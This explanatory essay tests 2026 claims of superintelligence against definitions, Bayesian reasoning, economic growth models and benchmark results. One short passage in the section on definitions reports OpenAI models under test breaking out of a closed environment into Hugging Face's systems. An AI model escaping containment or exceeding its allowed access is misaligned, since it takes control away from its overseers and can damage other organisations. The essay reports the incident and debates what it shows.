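# Do claims of superintelligence pass tests of capability, economics and social impact?

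## What is claimed, and what a test has to do

Superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that far surpasses the best humans in virtually all cognitive work. For most of the time since the 1960s, it was a topic for statisticians, philosophers and novelists. In 2026 several leaders of AI companies began to say that it had arrived or was close, and critics answered that the world looked much as it had before. Both camps cite evidence such as a mathematical proof, test scores, company accounts, job figures and economic growth. The exact wording of each claim matters because evidence against "superintelligence is here" may not count against "superintelligence is near", and vice versa.

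### The terms

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965), the British statistician Irving John Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine would be a better designer than any human and could design a machine better than itself. That machine could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human ability far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building one early.

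In the late 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defined a superintelligence as an intellect far cleverer than even the most gifted people in "practically every field", from social skills and general wisdom to creative work in science. Elsewhere Bostrom wrote of a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. Good's "all" is stricter than "practically every", which allows a few exceptions. Under either wording, a chess program that beats every human by a wide margin fails because it can only play chess. A system that did everything about as well as a competent office worker would also fail, because the comparison is with the best people in each field.

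That second system would come close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. People disagree about which humans and which tasks, and some set the bar for AGI nearly as high as Bostrom's. Demis Hassabis, who shared a 2024 Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures with AI, has proposed an "Einstein test" that very few humans would pass. According to La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google*, the tester would cut off a model's knowledge at 1901 and see whether it could reach by itself what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity.

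Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones, with less and less human work. Good argued that it would follow once an ultraintelligent machine existed. Many people in the industry now expect it to start earlier and lead to superintelligence. It could also start and then stall before reaching that level of ability, so signs of it are not enough to tell whether superintelligence is near.

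"Singularity" is the loosest of these words. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, lists several meanings. One is technological growth that has escaped human control. Another, which he takes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is the merging of people with AI through brain-computer interfaces. Others use the word for the point past which nobody can foresee the future, or for Good's intelligence explosion. Someone who says the singularity has begun may sincerely mean only that AI now helps to build AI.

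### Who has claimed what

In conversation, people tend to confuse the claims that superintelligence is here, that it will come within a year or two, and that it will come some day.

Elon Musk has made the plainest claim that superintelligence has arrived. On 22 November 2026 he wrote on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. He was replying to a post about the Riemann hypothesis, and El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) noted that he named no model and offered no specific evidence.

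On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's model. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and many mathematicians regarded it as the most important open problem in their field. The next day, two organisations that maintain proof-checking software and its library of mathematics certified both the statement and the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not yet decided whether to pay it to Alpöge.

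Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, drew a more careful conclusion from the same proof on the same day. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote, in a post quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. In his view, models now have the intelligence to far outdo people everywhere, but they still lack specialist knowledge, experiments and "plumbing", the practical infrastructure that connects a model to the work.

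Wang reasoned by analogy, and Raj (2026) laid out the steps in *Superintelligence is arriving*. In December 2024 a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began to solve the hardest problems in a well-known American mathematics contest. Those problems required more raw ability than most engineers or business people need in their daily work, but models still lacked specialist knowledge, context and practical skill. Over the next two years developers closed much of that gap, and models became strong at coding, cybersecurity and long practical tasks. Now a model has helped to solve what Wang thinks may be the most demanding problem humanity ever devised. He infers that practical skill will catch up again, this time at a level above the best humans.

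That is a forecast based on one earlier case, and it assumes that developers can quickly make up the shortfall in know-how and experiments. A system that still lacks know-how in many fields does not meet Bostrom's definition, and Wang did not say that it did. He gave no date for the arrival of superintelligence, but he wrote that humanity's actions "over the next year" would have great consequence, which puts him among those who expect it soon.

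Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, claims that the singularity has begun but not that superintelligence already exists, which is less than the headlines suggested. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said on the podcast *Relentless*, in an episode released on Saturday 25 July 2026. This wording comes from ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), and other outlets transcribed it slightly differently. Altman had more or less explained what he meant in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), where he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". He wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit", and he called the use of today's AI tools in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*, he also predicted in 2025 that AI would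 exceed human intelligence across the board by 2030, more than three years after the podcast. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) warned against taking the podcast remark as confirmation that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, is more cautious still. On 19 May 2026 he closed the opening show of Google's developer conference by saying humanity was at the "foothills of the singularity". A few hours later, in an interview for Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, he said he interprets the word to mean "the era that we're in". He told an audience at the same conference that full AGI was very few years away. According to La Gaceta, he does not expect the world to wake up on a particular day to an active superintelligence.

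Of these four men, only Musk said outright in 2026 that superintelligence exists. Some of the sharpest critics accept the third claim. Marcus allows that superintelligence may come, though "most likely not this decade". Others reject even that possibility. Common Dreams reported that in the political argument that followed Wang's post, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming."

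### No definition, no measure

Marcus wrote his reply in the summer, after Altman's podcast and before the Riemann proof. He complained that none of the executives had defined the singularity, and that as far as he knew nobody except him had asked them to. Hassabis had offered a definition in May, but it helps Marcus's case more than silence would have, because if "the singularity" means the present era, it has arrived by definition and no observation could show otherwise.

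So Marcus went through the other meanings himself. He argued that AI has not grown beyond human control, because people can still switch the systems off. In July, however, OpenAI models under test had broken out of a closed environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Marcus answered that a human at OpenAI had launched the exercise without the usual safeguards, and that a physical firewall would have prevented the break-in. Humans and machines have plainly not merged. To test Good's meaning, Marcus used ten tasks that an AGI as good as the best human should be able to do, taken from a bet he had made eighteen months earlier with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. By his count, current AI could do at most two of them, which would put it short of AGI and therefore of superintelligence.

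The inference holds if the ten tasks are fair and the count is right, but it is much stronger evidence against Musk's claim than against Wang's. A score of two out of ten in the summer of 2026 would be damning for a claim that superintelligence already exists, but it would be much weaker evidence about what systems will do in 2028.

One further meaning cannot be checked this way. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* relayed Bostrom's comparison of the singularity to falling into a black hole. A traveller who crosses the event horizon, the boundary from behind which nothing returns, notices no change at that moment. If the singularity is like that, nobody can tell whether it has happened from how the world looks. Bostrom saw only "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current AI, and said it still lacks the ability to learn continuously from experience. He compared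 using a current model to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is always the first day in the job.

Cole Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, had raised a deeper difficulty the previous December, writing that "it is not clear how we'd even measure" superintelligence. Donovan, a former White House science official and long-time supporter of fusion energy, has seen plenty of technologies promised too early. Fusion and code-breaking quantum computers at least have a target, since a reactor has to give out more energy than it takes in and a quantum computer has to break a given cipher.

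Parts of his essay have aged badly. He described language models as "bad at math", and within a year one of them had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The point about measurement has held up better. El Cronista reported that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and a persistent sceptic about language models, answered Musk's post by observing that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. The two men disagreed about which facts matter, without needing to dispute each other's facts. If a definition includes the phrase "practically every field", it is unclear how many exceptions are too many, or whether driving is one of the fields.

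Nobody can measure superintelligence directly, but people can test a claim of it by working out what should follow if the claim is true and then looking for those consequences.

### How much one observation can tell

Good was also a Bayesian, and Bayesian statistics supplies the rule for this. As Gizmodo explained, he started from a degree of belief and revised it as evidence came in. He did not believe in God, but he gave God's existence a small positive probability, because no evidence can change the mind of someone who is completely certain.

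What matters is a ratio. Take an observation, and estimate how probable it would be if the claim were false and how probable it would be if the claim were true. If it is nineteen times likelier with the claim false, it is strong evidence against the claim. If it is equally likely either way, it is no evidence at all, however striking it looks. In symbols, with the upright bar standing for "given that":

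odds of the claim afterwards = odds beforehand × P(observation | claim true) ÷ P(observation | claim false)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone thinks it 50% likely that superintelligence has been at work in the economy for a year, and the growth figures for that year turn out to be ordinary. Assume that ordinary growth has a 95% chance if the claim is false but only a 5% chance if it is true, since millions of tireless workers better than any human expert ought to affect growth noticeably. The probability that the claim is true and growth is ordinary is then 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, and the probability that the claim is false and growth is ordinary is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. Given ordinary growth, the probability of the claim falls from 50% to 0.025 ÷ 0.500, or 5%.

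Suppose the claim is only that superintelligence will come within two years. Even if that is true, ordinary growth today is quite likely. Its chance is, say, 85%, a little below 95% because some early effects might already be visible. The same calculation gives 0.425 ÷ 0.900, or 47%, so the belief hardly changes. It would take about 27 independent observations as weak as this one to lower the belief as much as a single observation did for the first claim. For the claim that superintelligence will come some day, the two chances are practically equal, so this year's growth has no bearing on it.

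The pattern holds for other starting beliefs. Someone who was 90% sure that superintelligence was already at work would drop to 32% after seeing the same growth figures, while someone who was 90% sure that it would be at work within two years would drop only to 89%.

The number most open to dispute is the first 5%, the probability of a year of ordinary growth if superintelligence exists. Businesses take time to reorganise around a new technology, and the delay between a technology being able to do something and the economy making use of it is called the diffusion lag. If the lag is long, a year of ordinary growth is not very surprising even with superintelligence. If the 5% is raised to 60%, a believer who starts at even odds ends at 39% instead of 5%. So when a proponent says that economic effects come late and a critic says that they should be visible by now, they disagree about this probability.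 A proponent who says the lag keeps this year's growth figures from counting against the claim also can't use them as evidence for it.

The same rule applies to impressive results, where the usual mistake is to compare the claim with too weak an alternative. The Riemann proof would settle the matter if the only alternative to superintelligence were feeble AI. But the serious alternative is an AI that is superb at some kinds of work and poor at others, and the proof would be much less surprising from such an AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, described something close to this uneven AI when he reacted to the proof. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces his comment that the methods should carry over to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. If he is right, the proof is better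 evidence that superintelligence is coming soon than that it is already here.

The executives' statements are weak evidence by this standard. Marcus remarked that outlandish claims are practically in a chief executive's job description, and a claim that someone would make whether or not it was true is almost no evidence for it. A statement against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, has dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week, although he may have other reasons for wanting the public calm.

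### The kinds of evidence

Much of the evidence concerns agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a browser. Researchers often compare models and agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

Benchmarks tend to use checkable tasks, whose results someone can quickly mark right or wrong, usually with a program. The Riemann proof is an extreme case. Alpöge published roughly 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, and no human could read it all. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small program called the kernel checks the chain of logic from basic axioms for gaps. Programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others.

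An ambiguous task has a goal, limits or standard of success that nobody has fully stated, so it takes judgment. Examples are choosing which research question to spend the next two years on and calming a customer whose complaint is only half justified. The "general wisdom and social skills" in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence are almost entirely abilities for ambiguous tasks. A model could therefore top every checkable benchmark while a large part of that definition remained untested.

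Controlled tests of both sorts of task show what systems can do under known conditions. Theoretical arguments come before them, because the meaning of a test score depends on whether intelligence is one quantity and whether more of it would be enough to get things done in the world. AI companies' records of agents in daily use cover messier work than benchmarks do, but the companies choose what to publish. Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research bear directly on recursive self-improvement. Spending, revenue and share prices show what investors and customers are willing to pay for. Studies of firms and national statistics show whether people who use AI produce more. Observers of society look for changes in jobs, science, security and public debate. Forecasts and wagers attach dates and odds to the claims, so that they can be checked against what happens.

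## Theory: is intelligence one quantity, and is more of it enough?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion treats thinking as a single ability and concludes that improving it would change the world. Critics dispute both claims. Some doubt that thinking is a single ability, and expect that a machine that became superb at mathematics would learn to run a hospital ward no faster than before. Others grant that a machine could think well about everything, but doubt that a shortage of thinking is what holds the world back.

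### One ability or many

In November 2026 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asked readers of his blog Overcoming Bias to imagine a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics. People who learn mathematics well tend to learn other hard things well, so a country could sensibly choose its best mathematics students and train them for its most important jobs. But if it taught them only mathematics and tried to live by selling mathematical advice, it would stay poor, because the world buys little of that advice and skill in mathematics improves people's work in other trades too little.

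Hanson thinks AI companies may be in a similar position. Their systems have improved fastest at mathematics and coding, which many people attribute to how easily a program can check the results. Whether those gains help elsewhere depends on what makes a mind smart. It might have a few powerful ways of learning to learn that apply to any subject, or a large library of methods for particular tasks. If it is a library, smarter people mostly have better brain hardware, which lets them use the same inherited methods faster and more reliably. Hanson bets on the library, and so expects that an AI that improved itself to superhuman mathematics would not learn most other jobs much faster and would still take decades to spread through the economy. He adds that AI revenue and programmers' pay look too ordinary to suggest a more dramatic change, but he bases his bet on his view of human minds.

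The step from human minds to AI is the weakest in the argument. People took many generations to build the library Hanson describes, but a language model gets a good part of it at the start, from human writing. Hanson himself credits that writing for AI's skill at essays. If a model already has most of the library, a better model might well be better at everything at once, as a person with a better brain is. But a model cannot learn from text the part of a job that nobody writes down, so the argument is most convincing for jobs where that part is large.

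In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and there is no natural way to sort them into types and weight each type. Whether a given AI ranks above or below a given human therefore depends on which reasonable set of weights is used.

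Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it mixes superhuman and subhuman performance in unfamiliar patterns. A program that labels images can be right about thousands of them and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Critics, including Marcus, have used such errors as evidence that these programs have only a superficial grasp of what they label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that one egregious mistake would place a system far below humans only if intelligence were a single scale. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Silly errors alone therefore don't disprove great general ability, and one excellent result, such as a high IQ score, doesn't prove it. By the same reasoning, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't prove it either.

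Bostrom's definition of superintelligence depends little on intelligence being a single quantity. A system far ahead of the best humans in practically every field would come out ahead under almost any weighting of those fields, so nobody has to add them up. A single scale matters more for the popular picture of intelligence rising along an ever steeper curve. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that even the existing scales have no natural unit, so a rise in IQ from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as one from 85 to 100. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, however, think a system with great strengths and lasting gaps is much more likely than one that meets Bostrom's definition by beating people at nearly everything.

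In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth co-author also propose giving up the word "general". They argue that humans seem general only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, yet it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better than he does, so in their view humans are bad at chess and Carlsen is much less bad than the rest. They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no single learning method works best on every problem. With limited resources, a system that concentrates on folding proteins should do it better than one that also has to fold laundry.

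They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI. A system has it if it can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. Testers would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills.

Hassabis and Musk had already objected to this line of argument in December 2025. They argued that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough of these, and so cover only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

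That is true, but most of the problems the theorem covers have no pattern and are of no interest to anyone. The jobs people pay for have a lot in common, such as language, planning and some arithmetic. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure and can hurt when they compete. No theorem can settle how much structure nursing shares with number theory, which is a factual question, but their proposed measure might. A tester could give an unfamiliar job, such as bookkeeping, to two models, one with much more training in mathematics, and time how long each takes to become good at it. If Hanson is right, the extra mathematics should make little difference.

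### Why test scores rise together

Nobody has run that test on a large scale, so people who believe in a common ability point to existing scores. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability, which he called *g*, explained this. AI models show the same pattern. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research group Epoch AI, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models, using a measure on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median for a pair of benchmarks was 0.73, and it was still 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

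Statisticians also ask how much of the variation in scores a single number per person or model can explain. In people, it typically explains 40% to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Estimates for AI models vary widely. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives about half, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives 75%, for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer found 90%, for 19 models on five benchmarks. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found 65.6%.

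These figures overstate the case for one ability, because they mix old models with new ones. In a school with children of all ages, the taller children know more words, but height doesn't cause vocabulary. Similarly, models from 2019 are bad at nearly everything and models from 2025 are good at nearly everything, so their scores on different benchmarks would rise together even without a single underlying ability. Krakauer therefore split the models by period. Among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, one factor accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks. Among four models from late 2024 and 2025, when developers had begun to train models to reason at length before answering, it accounted for only 64%. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, as Krakauer says, but the drop is not what one would expect if a single ability increasingly determined performance.

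The scores could also rise together because developers work on everything at once. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability drives all the scores, from a "contingent" one, in which the abilities are separate and companies pay to improve each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI did find a weak second pattern that distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at agent tasks but less good at vision and advanced mathematics. It took this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and that work had not produced equal gains in mathematics. Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but that fits either world, because Anthropic may have worked on mathematics separately.

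How developers train the models is better evidence than how the models' scores correlate. Models trained simply to predict the next word of web text did well at many language tasks that specialised programs had dominated, which shows that one training method can carry over to many fields. But the models' breadth may come from the breadth of the text, so this doesn't quite show that skill in one field carries over to others. Developers now buy specialised practice material for particular industries. If they use the same method in all of these industries but need fresh material for each, the method carries over, but the skill, which is what Hanson's claim is about, may not.

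The common factor looks weaker still when humans take the same tests. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles that many models fail, but score near chance on graduate-level science questions that models answer well, so one index cannot rank people and models together. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) fitted four skills instead of one and predicted held-out scores much better. As of late August 2026, its estimates put the leading models above every human group on scientific knowledge, while human experts still led on abstract puzzles. The lab had only 6% of the possible scores, and four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently.

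There is decent evidence for a common factor among AI models on the kinds of task that benchmarks cover. A model that does well on one benchmark will probably do well on another. This helps little in comparing a model with a person, or in predicting how well it would do work that no developer has trained it for and no benchmark contains.

### Whether thinking is the slow part

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, argues in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that even a system that thought better than the best humans about everything would not have unlimited power. His example is the atomic bomb. The United States gathered some of the best physicists alive at Los Alamos to design it, but the historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of nearly $2 billion.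 The plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%.

The share of the money spent on each part of the project doesn't measure how difficult that part was. The work that took 4% was indispensable, and the plants needed plenty of thinking too. A cleverer designer might also have reduced the 80% by finding a cheaper way to produce the uranium. The figures do show that a project can have brilliant designers and still spend most of its money on something other than design.

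Computer engineers have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law. Call the time a whole job takes 1. A share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster, so it now takes *s*/*k*, and the rest still takes 1 − *s*. The job as a whole therefore speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

| Share of the work that speeds up (*s*) | Whole job, if that share is 10 times faster | Whole job, if that share takes no time |
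|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 times faster | 1.43 times faster |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

If AI can do 30% of the work, even an infinitely fast AI makes the whole job only 1.43 times faster, and most of that gain has already come by the time the AI is ten times faster than people. If it can do 99%, the limit is 100 times. Two people can therefore agree about how intelligent AI is, yet one expects a modest effect and the other an enormous one, because they disagree about the share of the work it can do, *s*, and how fast that share grows.

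The growth of *s* matters as much as its present size. In another invented example, *s* starts at 30% and AI does its share of the work instantly. If AI takes over another three percentage points of the work each year, after six years the whole will run about 1.9 times as fast as it would with humans alone. If AI instead takes over half of the remaining human work each year, the whole will run about 91 times as fast. The dispute over whether intelligence is one ability or many matters here because *s* will probably rise slowly if an AI has to learn each job separately, but could rise very quickly if the AI is good at learning in general.

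Mukunda expects progress to be slow. Intelligence is most useful where feedback is fast and clear, as in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, so people apply it there first, and the remaining problems are those where it helps least. Finding a cure for cancer, for example, requires experiments on living systems, which take years to respond. He quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who believes in very rapid progress but asked in 2024 which other inputs run short once intelligence is plentiful. Amodei noted that particle physicists already have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them.

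But clever people also find ways around slow feedback. Mukunda himself tells how the Wright brothers tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, which was much quicker than building 200 aircraft. The formula leaves this out because it keeps the rest of the work fixed. Suppose thinking takes 30% of the time in a research project and experiments take the other 70%. Cutting the thinking time to zero makes the project 1.43 times as fast, but if better thinking also halves the number of experiments, the project becomes 2.9 times as fast.

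In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to the whole economy and calls the steps that fail to speed up "weak links". The owner of a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s but is not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, gives two of Jones's examples. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so under the formula, unlimited free software would add about 2% to output. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which Jones takes to be half of the economy's inputs, output would rise by 19%.

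The formula would give 100% for that second case, and the gap needs explaining. Amdahl's law describes something like a single team, which can put all the time it saves on one step into the next. An economy can't easily do that, because a redundant lawyer does not become an electrician overnight. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use an equation that allows for this, in which *Y* is total output and *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on are the outputs of the separate tasks:

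*Y* = (*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. If half of the tasks by value become unlimited and the rest stay unchanged, total output rises by a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)). This factor is 1.19 when σ is 0.2, which matches Jones's 19%, and 1.35 when σ is 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use. The gain should grow as people move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, so these small figures are a better guide to the first years than to the eventual effect.

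As evidence for a low σ, Jones and Tonetti point out that computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously in that time. When a technology becomes very cheap but people can't use it in place of other things, they end up spending less on it, so its share of the economy can shrink. Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety* describes how spending shifts instead to health care, education and other work that depends on human time, which economists call the Baumol effect.

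Past growth also seems to have come more from *s* than from *k*. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks, American business productivity (output beyond what extra labour and capital explain) would have grown 87% less by 2023. I would not rely on the exact percentage, because they had no direct record of when machines took over each task and asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead, a step they themselves call "heroic".

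### Models in which growth explodes

Other economists start from much the same mathematics and get explosive growth. Growth in an ordinary economy is limited because it can build more machines but not more workers. If AI can replace workers, that limit disappears, because output pays for more AI, which produces more output. If AI also does the research, technology improves too, and each doubling of output takes less time than the one before. If output doubled in 20 years, then in 10, then in 5, and so on, those periods would add up to 40 years, so output in the model would become infinite by then. A real economy would reach some limit that the model leaves out.

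Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, found that growth models consistently predict explosive growth if AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks. But even if automation became nearly complete, they thought explosive growth by the end of this century only "about as likely as not". They also noted that many of the arguments against it depend on σ being small. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) adds investment to the loop. Spending on computing power lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. This model also relies on AI being able to take over work across the economy.

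In a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, which *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's own model also allows explosive growth. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

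Those dates are not firm. The March 2026 version of the paper carries a warning that its numbers may change, and they have. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), written earlier that month, quoted 4% more output by 2040 and an explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. By July the fastest scenario had growth rising to 13% a year by 2040, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come sooner.

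Jones warns that weak links may bring the risks of AI sooner even as they delay its benefits, because breaking one link can be enough to do great damage. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system long before it raised growth much.

Theory rules out inferring a transformed economy from one great proof, or weak AI from ordinary economic growth, without specifying what share of the work AI can do. But theory can't determine that share, how fast it is growing, or how much training in one field helps in another. These depend on the particular systems and jobs, so people have to find them out by giving the systems work to do.

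## Tests with checkable answers

Work is easiest to learn from when someone can mark it at once, and most of the evidence that AI is improving fast comes from such tasks. AI has improved so much on them that one of the hardest mathematics tests ever written for it remained difficult for little more than a year.

### How quickly hard benchmarks fell

That test is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of research-level math problems. When the tier launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 after finding errors in many FrontierMath problems. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer separate strong models. The two scores are not strictly comparable,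 because errors in the original answer key may have lowered the early score by marking correct solutions as wrong.

ARC-AGI-3 requires less knowledge. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, connects each model to the games through a harness, a program that shows the model the screen and passes back its moves. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, while the provider adapter harness lets a model use its maker's features for managing what it remembers during a long game.

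| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The November scores come from ARC Prize's announcement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in his review of GPT-6.2 Astra. The provider adapter raised the same model's score from 70% to 100% and cut the cost of the run from $24,200 to $4,100. Comparing models requires the standard score, though the adapter score may be more useful for judging what a finished product can do, provided that nobody tailored the adapter to this test. Comparing March's 0.5% with November's 100% would mix progress in the models with the effect of the adapter. Without the adapter, the score rose from 0.5% to 70% in eight months, which is still fast.

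### The time horizon

A percentage score is of little use once it nears 100. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, therefore measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, which has no upper limit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's tasks came from programming and AI research, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) pointed out, so its time horizons apply to that kind of work.

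To measure it, METR first has people with the relevant skills do the tasks, and records how long they take. Then the model attempts the same tasks, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* describes how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of *t*. Each doubling of the task's length, whether from one minute to two or from one day to two, cuts the odds of success by the same factor. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is the shorter length *h* ÷ 4^(1/*b*).

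How much shorter depends on *b*. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a *b* of about 0.58, which makes the curve very shallow. If the curve holds at both ends, the model had a 95% chance of success only on tasks of about two minutes, but a 33% chance on tasks of 16 hours.

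Tasks of the same length seem to differ greatly in how hard they are for Opus 4.5. If the model had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or 93 minutes. The measured 80% horizon is only 27 minutes. The model fails at some short tasks and succeeds at some long ones, so a user who wants reliable results has to keep to tasks so short that the model usually succeeds at even the hard ones.

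Which of the two figures matters depends on whether someone checks the work. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* includes the objection that a 50% success rate is excellent for a researcher who reviews every result and keeps the good ones, but disastrous when the output goes straight to a customer. By that account, unsupervised commercial use needs a success rate somewhere between 95% and 99.9%. METR's chart gives no horizon for those rates.

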